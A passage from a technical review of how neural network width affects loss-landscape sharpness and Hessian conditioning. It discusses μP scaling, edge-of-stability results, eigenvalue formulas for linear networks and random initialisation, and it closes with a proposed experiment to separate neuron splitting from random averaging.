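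In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks and transformers of different widths. In a two-layer convolutional network under μP, the sharpness curves for all widths nearly coincided and levelled off close to the stability limit. Under the scaling that leads to lazy training, sharpness fell as width increased, because features barely changed in wide networks and progressive sharpening weakened.

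Sharpness stays constant across widths under μP because of how Noci and colleagues define it. In their version of μP, the step size for SGD is η₀N, where N is the width, and they plot the eigenvalues of N·H instead of the Hessian H. If the largest eigenvalue of N·H stays near 2/η₀, the largest eigenvalue of H is near 2/(η₀N), so it still halves whenever the width doubles.

Changing the units of the weights can remove this fall. If we write every weight as w = √N u and train u instead of w, all curvatures become N times larger and the equivalent step size becomes η₀, but the network computes the same outputs at every step of training. Its ordinary sharpness is then the same at every width, so a fall in sharpness can be an effect of the units. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) uses a parameterization of this kind, in which the step size for gradient descent does not depend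 on width. Rescaling all the weights by the same factor leaves the condition number unchanged, but rescaling layers by different factors can change it.

Later results are consistent with the width-independent limit. Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2026), in *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves*, found that at the edge of stability the largest eigenvalue was about 2 divided by the step size at every width they tested, though it departed from this value at small batch sizes. When networks train at this limit, the step size determines their sharpness, so comparing sharpness across widths reveals little about which minima the architecture has. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) treats the constant sharpness as partial support for using the same step size at every width under μP, but notes that nobody has proved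 this in general.

The smaller eigenvalues are more informative about conditioning. Noci and colleagues tracked three of the ten largest eigenvalues in a three-layer network. The larger ones matched across widths, while the smaller ones levelled off at lower values in narrow networks. The leading eigenvalues were therefore closer together in wide networks, as in Sareen and colleagues' results. However, the trace of N·H approached the same value at every width. Noci and colleagues also cite Sagun and colleagues' earlier finding that spectra at the end of training look similar in networks of different sizes.

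With cross-entropy loss, it also matters when sharpness is measured. Noci and colleagues found that the late fall in sharpness began earlier in wider networks. After a fixed number of steps, a wide network can therefore be flatter simply because it has progressed further. Stopping at a fixed loss, as Sareen and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, reduces this problem.

### Linear networks where width has no effect

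In some linear networks, extra width leaves the final curvature exactly the same. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, studied balanced networks, in which WᵢWᵢᵀ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ for neighbouring layers. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the nonzero eigenvalues for two layers are

sᵢ + sⱼ

where the s values are the singular values of the linear map that the network computes. For a map from two inputs to two outputs with singular values 4 and 1, the eigenvalues are 8, 5, 5 and 2, so k = 4. This holds for two hidden neurons and for 2,000. The wider network has 8,000 weights instead of 8, and all its additional eigenvalues are zero.

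Xu and colleagues' formula for where SGD ends in a linear network with noisy labels also has no width term, once the hidden layers are wide enough to represent the target map. Both results concern linear networks, and Singh and colleagues' sharpness predictions failed on raw inputs with uneven variances. Still, the two results show that extra width need not improve conditioning, even when training reaches a global minimum.

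Other ways of enlarging a linear network do lower its sharpness. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analyses networks that add up the outputs of P separate pathways, each with L layers. When the pathways contribute equally, the largest eigenvalue is proportional to P^(2/L − 1). With four layers, using four pathways instead of one halves it. The main curvature for every singular value of the target falls by the same factor, so the minimum becomes flatter, but the corresponding directions do not become better conditioned relative to one another.

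### Better conditioning from the random start

Width can also improve conditioning because a wide network averages over more random weights. Noci and colleagues analysed a linear network with D inputs, N hidden neurons and one output, trained on D examples that each switch on a single input. Its tangent kernel, which has the same condition number as the Hessian at zero loss, is proportional to

EEᵀ + ‖V‖²·I

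where E contains the incoming weights, V the outgoing weights, and I is the identity matrix. All the weights start as independent random numbers with variance 1. For large D, random matrix theory gives a starting condition number of about 5 when N = D and about 2 when N = 8D. It approaches 1 as the width grows further.

No neuron in this network is a copy of another. In the lazy regime the kernel hardly changes, so a very wide network also ends training with k close to 1. Under μP the features do change, but the equations for the kernel no longer contain the width, which affects only the random variation at the start. In the limit of infinite width, gradient flow ends at

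k = 2y/(y + 1), with y = √(1 + D‖w*‖²)

where w* is the vector of correct coefficients. With eight inputs and a w* of length 1, k is 1.5. A steady improvement with width that levels off is therefore what random averaging predicts too.

Under the standard parameterization, width also changes how close training starts to the stability limit. In the same linear model, the kernel's average eigenvalue at the start is about N/D + 1. With eight inputs, it rises from 2 at width 8 to 33 at width 256. The stability limit for a step size of 0.1 is 20, so the widest network starts above it and the narrowest usually starts below. Lee and Lee found that the effective step size alone can change the final sharpness, so using one step size for all widths does not separate the effect of width from that of the effective step size.

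### How to separate the explanations

If even splitting were the main cause, extra width should help sigmoid networks more than ReLU networks, which can get the same improvement by rescaling. Sareen and colleagues found improvement with both. This makes other causes more plausible, though splitting could still be the main one, because training may fail to find the best rescaling.

A direct test could compare three networks at the same final loss:

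1. a narrow network with random starting weights
2. a wide network made by splitting every neuron of that narrow network evenly before training
3. an equally wide network with independent random starting weights

The second network splits each neuron into m copies after the activation. These copies stay identical, so splitting only multiplies the narrow network's steps by m for the outgoing weights and by 1/m for the incoming ones. This isolates the preconditioning effect of splitting. The third network adds the effects of random averaging and of extra neurons that can learn different features.

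Repeating the comparison with very small steps would remove the influence of the stability limit, and a sweep over larger steps would show how much the limit matters. The networks should be small enough to compute every eigenvalue of the Hessian. This is easy for a student with eight inputs, 64 hidden neurons and eight outputs, which has only 1,096 parameters, including biases. Training it to essentially zero loss would make truly flat directions easier to tell apart from shallow ones.

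If the second network achieved most of the third's improvement in k, splitting would be enough to explain the improvement. If only the third improved, the cause would be the random start or the extra freedom. Merging the third network's nearly identical neurons would provide a further check. The splitting formula should predict the third network's nonzero eigenvalues from those of the merged network, unless the spare neurons were doing something else.
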